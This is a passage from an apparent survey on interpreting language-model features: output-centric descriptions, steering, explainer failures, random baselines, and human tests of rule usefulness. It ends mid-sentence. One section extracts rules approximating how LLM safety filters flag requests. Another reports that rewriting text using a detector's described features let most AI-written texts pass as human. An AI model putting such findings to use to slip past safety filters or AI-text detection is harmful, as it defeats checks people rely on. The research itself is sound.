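If descriptions based on inputs are a poor guide to what a unit does, the explainer can be given evidence about outputs instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to collect it. The first, VocabProj, uses the last step of a language model, which turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It applies that step to the feature's direction $v_f$ alone:

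$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

where LayerNorm rescales the direction and $W_U$ converts it into token scores. The explainer reads the fifty tokens with the highest scores and the fifty with the lowest. This takes one matrix multiplication and no example texts. The second method, TokenChange, is a true intervention. It amplifies the feature on 32 short passages and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

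One feature was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it made words about war more likely. Neither description is wrong, and together they suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which is hard to guess from either one alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the target model wrote one set of texts with the feature amplified and one set with each of two random features amplified. A judge had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

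Descriptions from activating examples did better on the input test, where 86% passed for neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 71% of those from VocabProj. VocabProj did better on the output test, where 57% of its descriptions passed for one set of Gemma 2 features, compared with 49% of those from activating examples. For Gemma 2, an explainer given both kinds of evidence beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. The input test is lenient, since any difference in the right direction passes, and many descriptions of either kind still fail the output test.

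The researchers also compared the two descriptions of 100 features by hand. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output description was more general or added a different aspect, as with trade wars. The researchers looked only at descriptions that had passed both tests, so clear mismatches are probably more common among features in general.

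Output descriptions work only when a feature promotes recognisable words. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features whose highest-scoring tokens form a coherent set, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 met their criteria. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, almost none did, though many features there lined up with particular *input* tokens. A feature in an early layer mostly affects later layers, so its direction may not translate directly into output words.

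An ablation supported the interpretation of the features that qualified. Liu and Deng removed each feature from a text that strongly activated it and measured how much the score of its top token changed. They paired each feature with a comparable one that lacked a coherent set of tokens. Removing the qualifying feature caused the larger change in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

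### The strength of the push

Amplifying or suppressing a feature to change what a model writes is called *steering*. Researchers often check a feature's label by steering the feature at one typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the strength and found that a feature could have different kinds of effect at different strengths. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most contained phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added different multiples of the feature's direction while the model answered questions such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 answers at each strength.

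| Multiple added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature made disclaimers rarer, which shouldn't happen if the feature simply produced them. At +500, many answers instead described deep contemplation and introspection. The label indicated when the feature was active, but not what amplifying it would do.

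Some of this happened because steering damaged the model's output. Only 12 of the 96 answers at a steering strength of +500 were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. For another Qwen feature, the apparent reversal at high strength was almost entirely due to this kind of damage, as 89% of the outputs were loops or jumbled words.

A feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence. After moderate suppression, the share of answers written mainly as "we" instead of "I" rose from 6% to 100%, and the text was about as varied as before. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe this as "we" replacing the disclaimer, but 61% still contained a disclaimer, down from 97%, so most contained both. The 36 answers at each suppression strength also came from only three questions.

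The study doesn't establish how often labels fail in this way. A search through fifty Qwen features found no other clear case, but Qwen's text usually became repetitive at the strengths where its style changed. The labels also came from the models' answers to a small set of prompts, and examples from a broader collection of text might have revealed the second style.

The same study shows that testing features one at a time can miss what they do together. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features at a moderate strength left a recipe for tomato soup intact. In 4 of 12 attempts, suppressing all three produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of some of the content. Across six prompts, this happened in 7 of 72 outputs, and in none of 360 when the researchers suppressed five other sets of three features. Stronger overall suppression explains part of the difference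 between one feature and three, since suppressing a single feature about twice as strongly also produced the codes, though in only 1 of 90 outputs. If ablating one feature changes nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

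## How do rules written by language models fail?

A low score on any of these tests shows that a rule and the network disagree, but not which step caused the disagreement. The inputs in the group may have nothing in common. If they do share a pattern, the examples may be a misleading sample, the explainer may misread them, or it may find the pattern but describe it in words that other readers can't apply. The remedy depends on the step, because a better prompt won't help if the inputs have nothing in common, and retraining a sparse autoencoder won't fix a badly worded rule.

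| Where the error enters | Typical result | Test that exposes it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | A plausible rule for inputs that share nothing, or a rule with unexplained exceptions | Comparison with random groups and with similar features | Split or discard the group, or retrain the autoencoder |
| The examples | A rule that fits the sample but is too broad or too narrow | Fresh inputs, including hard negatives | More varied examples |
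| The explainer | A rule that ignores some positives or comes from general knowledge | Applying the rule to the explainer's own examples | Feedback on the mistakes, or another explainer |
| The wording | A rule that readers apply differently | Two judges, or new inputs written from the rule | Explicit exclusions and thresholds, or code |

### Sorting the failures: DECODE

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool for diagnosing failed explanations, and tried it on all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the tool displays twenty activating excerpts, five from each quarter of the activation range. It also displays explanations by three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and their scores for detection, fuzzing and similarity of embeddings. The user puts each feature into one of five categories:

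- *Well-explained*: the explanations describe what the excerpts share.
- *Noisy activation*: the excerpts have no coherent pattern.
- *Incoherent splitting*: two features divide one concept along an arbitrary line.
- *Missed syntax*: the explanations leave out a surface pattern, such as a common prefix.
- *Missed context*: the explanations leave out a common topic, field or tone.

Noise and splitting are faults of the autoencoder, while missed syntax and missed context are faults of the explainer. Kim and colleagues include no category for unclear wording because they assume the explanations are legible.

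The user first compares pairs of features with similar directions to find splits, then decides whether each remaining feature's explanations are adequate, and finally looks for the cause of each failure. Nobody could inspect every feature, so a classifier learns from the user's labels and labels the rest. Three interpretability researchers each worked through the whole process in about two hours, with these results:

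| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

On these figures, the problem lies in the group for about 45% of features and in the explainer for only 5% to 9%. But the experts gave a final category by hand to just 88, 85 and 106 features, and the classifier labelled the rest. To check the labels, one of DECODE's developers went through the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised, consulting labels and reasons from Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues then calculated a mean F1 across the five categories, which was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' labels but only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's.

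The classifier may do better on ordinary features, since the tool is designed to pick difficult ones for the experts. The totals are still rough. The default cutoff for adequate explanations was set to divide the features about in half, so the near-even split between successes and failures may partly reflect that choice. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that features with several meanings may need their own category. For example, a feature for both power cuts and meter readings could easily be classified as noise.

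Combining the three experts' labels raised the score to 0.62, from about 0.40 for each expert's full set. Nearly all of this gain came from replacing the classifier's labels with another expert's manual ones. Most of the 16,384 features have no manual label, so the improvement doesn't extend to them.

The tool's default cutoffs, applied without human judgement, identified only 10% of the noisy features among the 233 and passed 58% of them as well-explained, whereas the experts identified 67% to 87%. Explanations can therefore score well on features in which a careful reader finds no pattern. One possible reason is that the tests used randomly chosen negative examples, which are often easy to rule out even with a vague description.

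### Groups with arbitrary exceptions

One feature in the DECODE study activated on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Its explanation fitted these examples, but an expert who compared it with a similar feature noticed that the other one activated on "state". The first feature seemed to cover every other word beginning with "sta". The rule "words that begin with *sta*" is therefore too broad. Positive examples alone would never reveal the exception, but a hard negative containing "state" would.

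Tian and colleagues describe a related problem called *feature absorption*. Training penalises an autoencoder for having many active features. If its algebra feature can also represent the general mathematical content of a text about algebra, the autoencoder can reduce the number of active features by leaving its mathematics feature off. The rule "mathematics" is then wrong for texts about algebra, although a reader would expect it to apply to them.

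Splitting is probably more common than the experts' totals suggest, because the experts recognised only 23% to 44% of the cases in the reference set and the tool compares only features with fairly similar directions.

### Good scores for an untrained network

A group can also have a simple, accurate rule that has nothing to do with what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made copies of each model with random parameters, trained sparse autoencoders on the originals and the copies, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and judge explanations for 100 features per autoencoder.

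In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The difference was larger in small models, where the random versions scored lower. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every token new random numbers each time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the test detects a complete absence of pattern.

Random networks can have features that are easy to describe because the same word always enters the network as the same list of numbers. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ records which few of many properties are present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

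$$Wx = (WD)z$$

An autoencoder may still recover the properties because $z$ is the same, even though the directions are different. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication, but toy experiments suggested that these steps can also preserve the structure and perhaps strengthen it.

The rule "fires on the word *Tuesday*" may be correct even for a network that has learned nothing, so a high score for the rule doesn't show that training produced a concept of Tuesday.

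Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores missed. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, but in random ones most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. They also point to two earlier studies in which trained models did clearly better than random ones, one on transformers with a single layer and one on models that play chess.

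In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained target model but restricted the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's output direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. When GPT-4o mini judged fifty activating and fifty random texts per feature, explanations for this version scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

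This restriction is fairly loose. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, and the part of the autoencoder that determines when a feature fires was trained without this restriction. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed that part at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Those features may still be meaningful, because a random direction through a trained model's activations can pick up real structure.

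Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders. Both studies support reporting a random baseline next to any average score, but neither shows that a particular rule is false.

### When the examples mislead

*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) contains an early case of misleading examples. The paper studies a small network that adds three-digit numbers. For a given activation, a second network generated sums that produce nearly the same activation, and the researchers worked out what the sums had in common. They then gave such sums to Claude 3 to see whether a language model could do the same.

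One activation encoded the hundreds digits of the two numbers. Claude 3 partly recognised this, but added that the digits tended to be large and to total at least ten. Of the 81 possible pairs of hundreds digits, 45 total ten or more. If Claude 3 read five problems, as it did for some other activations, all five would fit by chance about 5% of the time:

$$(45/81)^5 \approx 0.05$$

Any one property is unlikely to fit a group by chance, but an explainer can notice dozens of properties, and a few will fit by accident. New problems with small hundreds digits would have exposed the mistake.

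Claude 3's answers almost always included the main pattern, and the false claims usually came near the end of its list. When an explanation lists several properties, it makes sense to test each one separately, because a single score for the whole list could be low even if the first claim is correct.

### Rules that ignore the examples

Claude 3 also missed patterns entirely. For an activation that encoded the tens digits of the two numbers, it wrote that none of the digits being added followed a consistent pattern. Some of its other rules fitted only some of the problems, and its answers often included this caveat.

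Newer explainers can still overlook positive examples. For one feature in the DECODE study, explanations converged on "careful examination of records", but an expert found several activating excerpts that didn't fit that description. The simplest check is to apply the rule to the examples the explainer has just read, as GnnXemplar does in every round. If the rule fails on those, there is no need to test it on held-out examples.

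An explainer may also rely on prior knowledge instead of the examples it is given. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can infer features of a language's grammar from examples. When the models couldn't recognise the language, they tended to default to the features most common among the world's languages. For instance, subjects usually come before objects, so a model can guess this word order correctly for most languages without using the examples, and only a language with the opposite order would show that it was guessing.

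An explainer might label a neuron "days of the week" even though it fires on "Monday" and "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", because the category is familiar and the explainer hasn't checked every day. The grammar study suggests asking models to cite the examples behind each answer, which would at least make unsupported claims easier to spot. Replacing familiar words with a code can also stop a model from relying on recall, but the model may still recognise a language if the code keeps its accents.

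*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) uses games to separate what a model already knows from what it infers. Each game combines ordinary conventions with a hidden rule that the researchers invented, and the model has to infer both from examples of legal play. A model familiar with such games could guess the conventions, but it has to infer the invented rule from the examples.

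### Bongard problems

The closest visual equivalent to writing a rule for an internal group is solving a *Bongard problem*, a type of puzzle from around 1970. The solver sees six pictures on the left and six on the right, and has to find a rule that holds for one side and not the other. For example, one side might contain triangles and the other circles, with size and position varying on both.

*Bongard-RWR+* (2025) tests vision-language models on problems with realistic pictures. InternVL 2.5 had an accuracy of 0.98 on problems that contrast one figure with two, and 0.78 on those that contrast three parts with five. MiniCPM scored 0.73 and 0.59 on the same contrasts. These models are now old, but *RuleForge* (2026) still lists abstract rule induction as a weakness of models that process images. It adds 108,797 problems with computer-generated scenes. Models have to explain the rule and write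 programs that create new scenes following it.

Some of the errors may come from vision. A model that miscounts the parts of a figure can't find a rule about their number, however well it reasons. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) therefore tests both whether models can apply the correct rule to the pictures when given it and whether they can find the rule themselves. An explainer that reads text doesn't have this vision problem, but separate tests would also be useful for networks, because a judge's failure to apply a rule and an explainer's failure to find one require different fixes.

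Inferring a rule is also different from stating it. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) scores models on how efficiently they play text games with hidden rules and, separately, on how well they describe the rules. A judge gives each description 0, 1 or 2 points, with 1 for partial recognition. The judge agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. Partial credit helps here because "the feature fires on days of the week" is much closer to the truth about the Wednesday neuron than "the feature fires on sport".

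### When explainers disagree

If two explainers describe the same group differently, at least one may be wrong. Kim and colleagues measure agreement by dividing the explanations into phrases and clustering phrases with similar meanings. A phrase from an explanation with $p$ phrases has a weight of $1/p$, so long explanations don't count for more. For three explainers, the consensus score is

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{n_k-1}{2}\,w_k$$

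where $n_k$ is the number of explainers that contributed to cluster $k$ and $w_k$ is the total weight of its phrases. If two explainers write "power cuts" and the third writes "power cuts; angry tone", the weight of the shared cluster is 2.5 and $S$ is 0.83. If the third writes only "unpaid bills", $S$ falls to 0.33.

High consensus doesn't guarantee a correct rule because explainers can make the same mistake, as "careful examination of records" showed. Low consensus is ambiguous too. In DECODE, the three explainers didn't all receive the same examples, so they may have disagreed because their examples differed, not because they interpreted them differently. Running one explainer several times on identical examples, and then on fresh samples from the same group, would separate these causes.

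It would also be better to compare rules by the messages they accept than by their wording. "Reports a power cut" and "has no electricity at home" are worded differently, but that doesn't matter if they accept the same messages. Two rules that differ only by the word "not" may accept opposite messages.

### Does permission to find no pattern help?

An explainer that must always write a rule will make one up when the group has no meaning. Allowing "no clear pattern" as an answer should help, but not enough. The explainer that Zhang and colleagues tested on single tokens had this option, and about two thirds of the rules it wrote for random features still had a balanced accuracy below 0.75.

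Language models can also miss real rules. In the addition experiment, one activation encoded whether the answer began with a 1, but Claude 3 reported that some examples had "no clear common information". Making an explainer more willing to report that it found no rule could therefore reduce invented rules but also lose real ones.

A stricter definition of a pattern may work better than only allowing the model to decline to write a rule. Goudarzi and colleagues required four of five mathematical solutions to share a specific approach, and their judges seldom found one in random sets but usually did in real clusters. Mixing random groups with real ones in this way measures both how often a model finds a pattern that isn't there and how often it misses a real one. Running the same prompts with and without the option to decline would show how much that option contributes.

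Researchers can also have the explainer write a rule for every group, then discard rules that fail on held-out examples. With twenty positives and twenty negatives, a rule that is no better than a coin toss has only about a 0.1% chance of getting thirty or more right. This test works even if the explainer can't identify its own guesses, but it needs hard negatives to catch rules that are too broad.

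### Words that don't fit the pattern

Sometimes the explainer finds a clear pattern in the examples but leaves part of it out of the explanation. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on the expression "under someone's belt" but was explained only as "belt". A language model asked to write texts about belts will probably write about clothing or car seats, which don't activate the feature.

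*FADE* combines several scores to identify such faults. It shares two of them, *clarity* and *purity*, with CircuitLens. Another, *responsiveness*, measures whether passages of ordinary text that fit the explanation activate the feature more strongly than those that don't. The explanation of the "belt" feature had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity, which suggests that it was close to the right idea but too imprecise. Another explanation was much too broad and had low responsiveness and purity. A third captured the main concept of a feature with several meanings, and its low purity showed that there were others.

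A single score can miss these differences. Puri and colleagues found that, among published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full set, and worse purity.

Vague wording also makes judges less consistent. Puri and colleagues had language models rate whether a text clearly expressed a concept, partly expressed it or didn't express it at all. When GPT-4o gave the middle rating, GPT-4o mini agreed only 45% of the time, compared with 93% when GPT-4o gave the lowest rating.

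Human readers have the same difficulty. One expert in the DECODE study read the explanation "missing", looked for excerpts about something missing, found few and rejected the explanation. The expert accepted it after looking more closely and seeing that the excerpts expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues attribute the error to reading the explanation before the examples, and recommend reading the examples first. A fuller rule, such as "says that something has been left out, in any words", would also have helped.

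Some rules are worded so loosely that almost nothing could contradict them. In one answer about addition, Claude 3 wrote that the sums shared "some or all" of four digits. Two unrelated sums will often share one digit by chance, so the statement is nearly always true and hardly helps predict the activation. Asking the explainer to specify which digits must match and to give an example that doesn't fit would produce a rule that a test could refute.

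## Who can use the rules, and when do other descriptions serve better?

A rule that closely matches a network's behaviour is of little use if readers can't apply it. Automatic tests don't measure whether readers can, so researchers also need evidence from people. Researchers can ask people which explanation they prefer, or test whether an explanation helps them predict what the network will do.

### A survey of preferences

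Armgaan and colleagues surveyed 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering and some knowledge of machine learning. Each of five questions showed two explanations of how a graph network recognises a class, one as text and one as a picture of a small graph, and participants chose the one they preferred. Text received 200 of the 300 votes, and 45 of the 60 people chose it more often than the pictures. The count of people is better evidence than the count of votes, because one person's five answers aren't independent.

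The survey measured preference rather than understanding. Participants were asked to consider how clear each explanation was and which they would rely on, but they didn't have to predict a class, and they were told on the welcome page that there were no right or wrong answers.

For one question, the researchers picked a small, simple picture, and the vote was closer, at 36 to 24. The preference for text may therefore depend partly on how cluttered the picture is. The researchers also left node attributes out of the text, because a picture can't display hundreds of them. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant participants didn't read full rules with keywords, such as the one for "Rule Learning" papers.

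### Forward simulation: can readers predict the model?

In *forward simulation*, a person reads an explanation and then predicts the model's output for new inputs. The score is the share of predictions that match its output.

Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues, in *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, applied this test to a classifier of time series (measurements taken in order, such as the electrical signal of a heartbeat). They selected three typical curves for each predicted class, and GPT-5.1 wrote rules from plots of these curves. The rules described predicted classes rather than internal groups, so the study is evidence about how well people can use such rules, not about what the classifier represents.

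A language model first stood in for the human reader and classified new curves using either the example curves or the rules that GPT-5.1 had written from them. The table shows its average agreement with the classifier.

| Dataset | Classes | Language model with example curves | Language model with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 2 | 70% | 97% |
| UMD | 3 | 38% | 92% |
| ECG200 | 2 | 70% | 67% |
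| SonyAIBORobotSurface1 | 2 | 58% | 57% |

People probably wouldn't gain as much from the rules on UMD as the language model did. With only the example curves, the language model did little better than guessing among three classes, but people in an earlier study scored 96% with the same kind of examples. The rules evidently made up for the language model's difficulty in reading the plots.

Twenty people, mostly computer science graduate students, then took a separate test on two of the datasets. Each person classified ten curves from one dataset using only the examples, and ten from the other using both the examples and the rules. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

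| Human results | Examples only | Examples and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chinatown, agreement with the classifier | 80% | 93% |
| Chinatown, confidence | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| ECG200, agreement with the classifier | 77% | 79% |
| ECG200, confidence | 2.7 | 4.1 |

On ECG200, the rules made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. With rules, people were more confident on ECG200 than on Chinatown, although they made more mistakes on ECG200. (The confidence figures for Chinatown are calculated from the published averages.) Such overconfidence could do harm if the classifier's decisions mattered.

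The rules' wording helps explain the difference. One Chinatown rule was to check whether the early values averaged below about 0.1. The ECG200 rules described several parts of the curve with words such as "sharp", "often" and "tends to", which participants complained were hard to apply in borderline cases. GPT-5.1 also wrote quite different rules for ECG200 on each attempt, which suggests that the examples had no single obvious difference.

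Only ten people took each version of each task, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The researchers also gave participants the set of rules that had scored best with the language model, and an average set might help less. Familiarity with time-series plots correlated with accuracy at 0.51, while familiarity with machine learning barely did. Readers may therefore need to know the kind of data more than they need to know about models.

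### Rules for the decisions of AI judges

Companies increasingly use language models to judge text, for example to block harmful requests. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from two such judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. Each judge is a target model, and the rules approximate its decisions.

GloVE starts with explanations of single decisions. For example, one filter wrongly marked a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. A separate language model lists reasons for and against this decision. Another method, LIME, varies the words in the question to find those that affect the decision most, and a language model discards any reason that these words don't support. The result is an explanation of the form "harmful because of cutting off heads, despite a culinary context".

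GloVE then groups similar reasons and replaces each group with a broader label. A program estimates whether each reason implies the new label, and GloVE merges only the reasons that pass a threshold. After several rounds, the remaining labels form the rules.

The word "despite" can mislead readers of these rules. In ordinary English, "harmful if it describes violence, despite a fictional setting" suggests that real violence is harmful too. But GloVE applies such a rule only if the text describes violence and meets at least one of the conditions after "despite". A person and GloVE could therefore classify a violent request with no fictional setting in opposite ways.

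On seven collections of test prompts, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of decisions. They matched or beat GELPE, a baseline that builds a decision tree from important words, on every collection. The rules agreed with LlamaGuard on 57% to 97% of decisions, but GELPE agreed with it more often on five of the seven collections. Agreement alone overstates how well GELPE performs, though. On XSTest, a collection that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, GELPE agreed with LlamaGuard 63% of the time but had an F1 of only 0.08, probably because it nearly always gave the same answer. GloVE's agreement was 60% and its F1 was 0.66.

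Gajcin and colleagues also ran a forward simulation, in which 18 people predicted a filter's decisions on ten XSTest prompts. People who had read GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had read GELPE's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Every group had an explanation, so the study can't establish whether either kind helped. Readers rated GloVE's rules as more useful, which is another case of people preferring an explanation that didn't make them clearly more accurate.

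On XSTest, the rules matched Granite Guardian's decisions 74% of the time and LlamaGuard's 60% of the time, so even a participant who applied them perfectly would make many mistakes. Gajcin and colleagues also acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

GloVE doesn't use the filter's activations. This is an advantage for someone who has access only to the filter's decisions, but the rules may not correspond to any internal group.

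### Detectors of AI-written text

A teacher who suspects that a student used AI needs a reason the student can dispute, and a neural network's score alone doesn't provide one. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) therefore build detectors whose parts have written descriptions.

They start with the language model Gemma 2 2B and collect sparse-autoencoder features from four of its layers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite describes each feature in at most twenty words. It then uses the description to predict how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature. The researchers keep a feature only if the predicted and true levels have a rank correlation above 0.7, and train a simple classifier on those that remain. It calculates the probability that a document is AI-written as

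$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i h_i\Big)$$

where $h_i$ is feature $i$'s highest activation anywhere in the document, $\beta_i$ is its weight, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Each feature's contribution is simply $\beta_i h_i$. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the total, which multiplies the odds of "AI-written" by about 2.7. An auditor can list the largest contributions next to their descriptions.

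The researchers tried features from a copy of Gemma trained as a detector and features from the original Gemma. These are the F1 scores, as percentages:

| Detector | Texts like the training data | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of writing style | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemma trained as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Described features of the trained detector | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
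| Described features of the original Gemma, with autoencoders adapted to the task | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

The detector in the third row comes closest to explaining the existing detector, and it does just as badly on the COLING test set. The detector in the last row does much better on that set, but it is a new detector, so its descriptions can't explain the existing detector's decisions.

Fidelity to the old detector matters less if an organisation replaces it with the new one. The descriptions still have to be accurate, because the classifier runs on activations rather than words. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some descriptions into search patterns. About half of the patterns matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

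In a more direct test of the descriptions, Gemini rewrote documents to remove one described property at a time, and the researchers compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's calculated contribution. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for academic peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for general text. This supports the descriptions on average, but a single listed reason may be unreliable for general text.

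The descriptions can also show when a detector relies on doubtful evidence. For peer reviews, one influential feature was a double colon after a bold heading, which occurred in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. A human reviewer who formats headings this way would look suspicious, so an auditor can decide whether the detector should use that feature. But the descriptions also help people evade detection. When Gemini rewrote AI-written texts three times using the list of active features, 60% to 100% of them passed as human, compared with at most 8.7% when it was simply asked once to make the text more human. The two extra rewrites may explain part of this difference.

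### Other descriptions of the same group

Researchers can describe what a network represents without asking a language model for a rule that separates positive from negative examples. For the electricity company's group of power-cut messages, the alternatives might look like this:

| Description | What the reader gets | What it requires | What a test can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule from positive and negative examples | "The writer has no electricity at the time of writing" | An explainer, and a judge or program | Whether the rule fits new messages |
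| Word cloud | power, dark, lights, outage, freezer | A clustering method, but no explainer | Whether people can guess the network's decision from it |
| Rule from feature importances | "Messages about power, lights and outages" | Access to the network's gradients, and an explainer | Whether the listed words affect the output |
| Direct translation of one activation | "A household without power is asking for help" | Language models trained for the task | Whether the text contains enough to rebuild the activation |

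### Word clouds

A word cloud, which displays the words in a group, is often enough when those words are near-synonyms. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) forms the groups with a learned dictionary of vectors. The method assigns each word's activations at one layer to a nearby entry in the dictionary. A second network then uses the entries, along with some information from the original activations, to predict the activations at a higher layer. All the words assigned to one entry form a concept.

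In a test reported in *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, by Garg, Yu and Sajjad, people saw only a word cloud and guessed the model's decision. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% for word clouds from ordinary clustering. Guessing from a word cloud is easier than forward simulation on new texts. Anyone who sees "superb", "outstanding" and "magnificent" will guess that the model called the review positive, but the cloud doesn't show which other reviews contain the concept.

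Word clouds can still reveal mistakes quickly. One film review praised an actor's impersonations, but the model classified it as negative. The cloud contained words such as "parody" and "fake", which suggests the model treated imitation as a criticism. But word clouds leave out context that a rule could include. For example, the word "entertainment" belonged to a positive concept in an enthusiastic review and a negative one in a harsh review.

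Garg and colleagues also removed a concept's direction from the model's representation of a sentence and measured how well a simple classifier could still predict the label. The largest effect was for RoBERTa on film reviews, where accuracy fell by 93%, to 0.06. They interpret this as leaving the model unable to recognise a positive review. But with two classes, a classifier with no information would be right about half the time, and one that scores 0.06 almost always gives the opposite answer. The removal had a strong effect, but it reversed the evidence for the label rather than erasing it. The effect was much smaller elsewhere, with falls of between 1.6% and 13.3% for Llama 2.

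### Rules from feature importances

GRAFT, the system that Sahoo and Mishra tested with planted attributes, gives the explainer a ranked list instead of positive and negative examples. It selects ten nodes per class and measures how much each attribute contributes to the class score. The measure, *Integrated Gradients*, raises all the attributes together from zero to their real values and adds up the effect of each one along the way:

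$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $x_i$ is the value of attribute $i$ and $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. GRAFT averages the sizes of these contributions over the ten nodes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gets the class name and the fifteen most important attributes, writes a rule and revises it once.

A ranked list doesn't show how the attributes combine. Suppose one network requires both "reward" and "policy", with the score $x_1x_2$, and another accepts either word, with the score $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. For a paper that contains both words, Integrated Gradients gives each word an importance of ½ in both networks. An explainer given only these numbers has no basis for choosing between "and" and "or". Averaging the absolute values of the importances also removes their signs, so a word that counts against the class could appear near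 the top of the list. Examples from outside the class would help with both problems.

The explainer also made comparisons without evidence. According to its rule for theory papers, reinforcement-learning papers score near zero on the same terms, but the printed prompt contains importances for only one class. Including the class name in the prompt is another problem, because a language model could easily associate "Reinforcement Learning" with "reward" and "policy" without any list of terms.

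People gave GRAFT's 34 rules average accuracy ratings of 4.4 to 4.8 out of 5, depending on the dataset. They saw each rule next to the class name and the five most important attributes, so they were judging whether the text matched the list. They didn't predict the network's output, and the study included no rules written from shuffled lists. More than 93% of all ratings were 4 or 5, which left little room to distinguish good rules from merely plausible ones.

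For finding suspicious attributes, though, GRAFT's list of attributes may be more useful than a rule. It comes from the trained network, takes about 28 seconds to compute for a standard citation graph on one processor core, and needs no language model. A list of each class's most common words takes under a second and can be almost as informative. With only twenty attributes per class on that graph, the network kept 79% of its accuracy using GRAFT's choices and 77% using the most common words. However, the list of common words doesn't show whether the network uses them.

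Before relying on a list, an auditor should retrain the network and compare the lists. On another citation graph, CiteSeer, the average overlap between lists from different training runs was 0.19, or about six shared attributes out of twenty.

### Translating activations directly

Another approach is to train a language model to turn an activation into text. In a *natural language autoencoder*, one model writes a description of an activation and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the average activation, one way to score the result is

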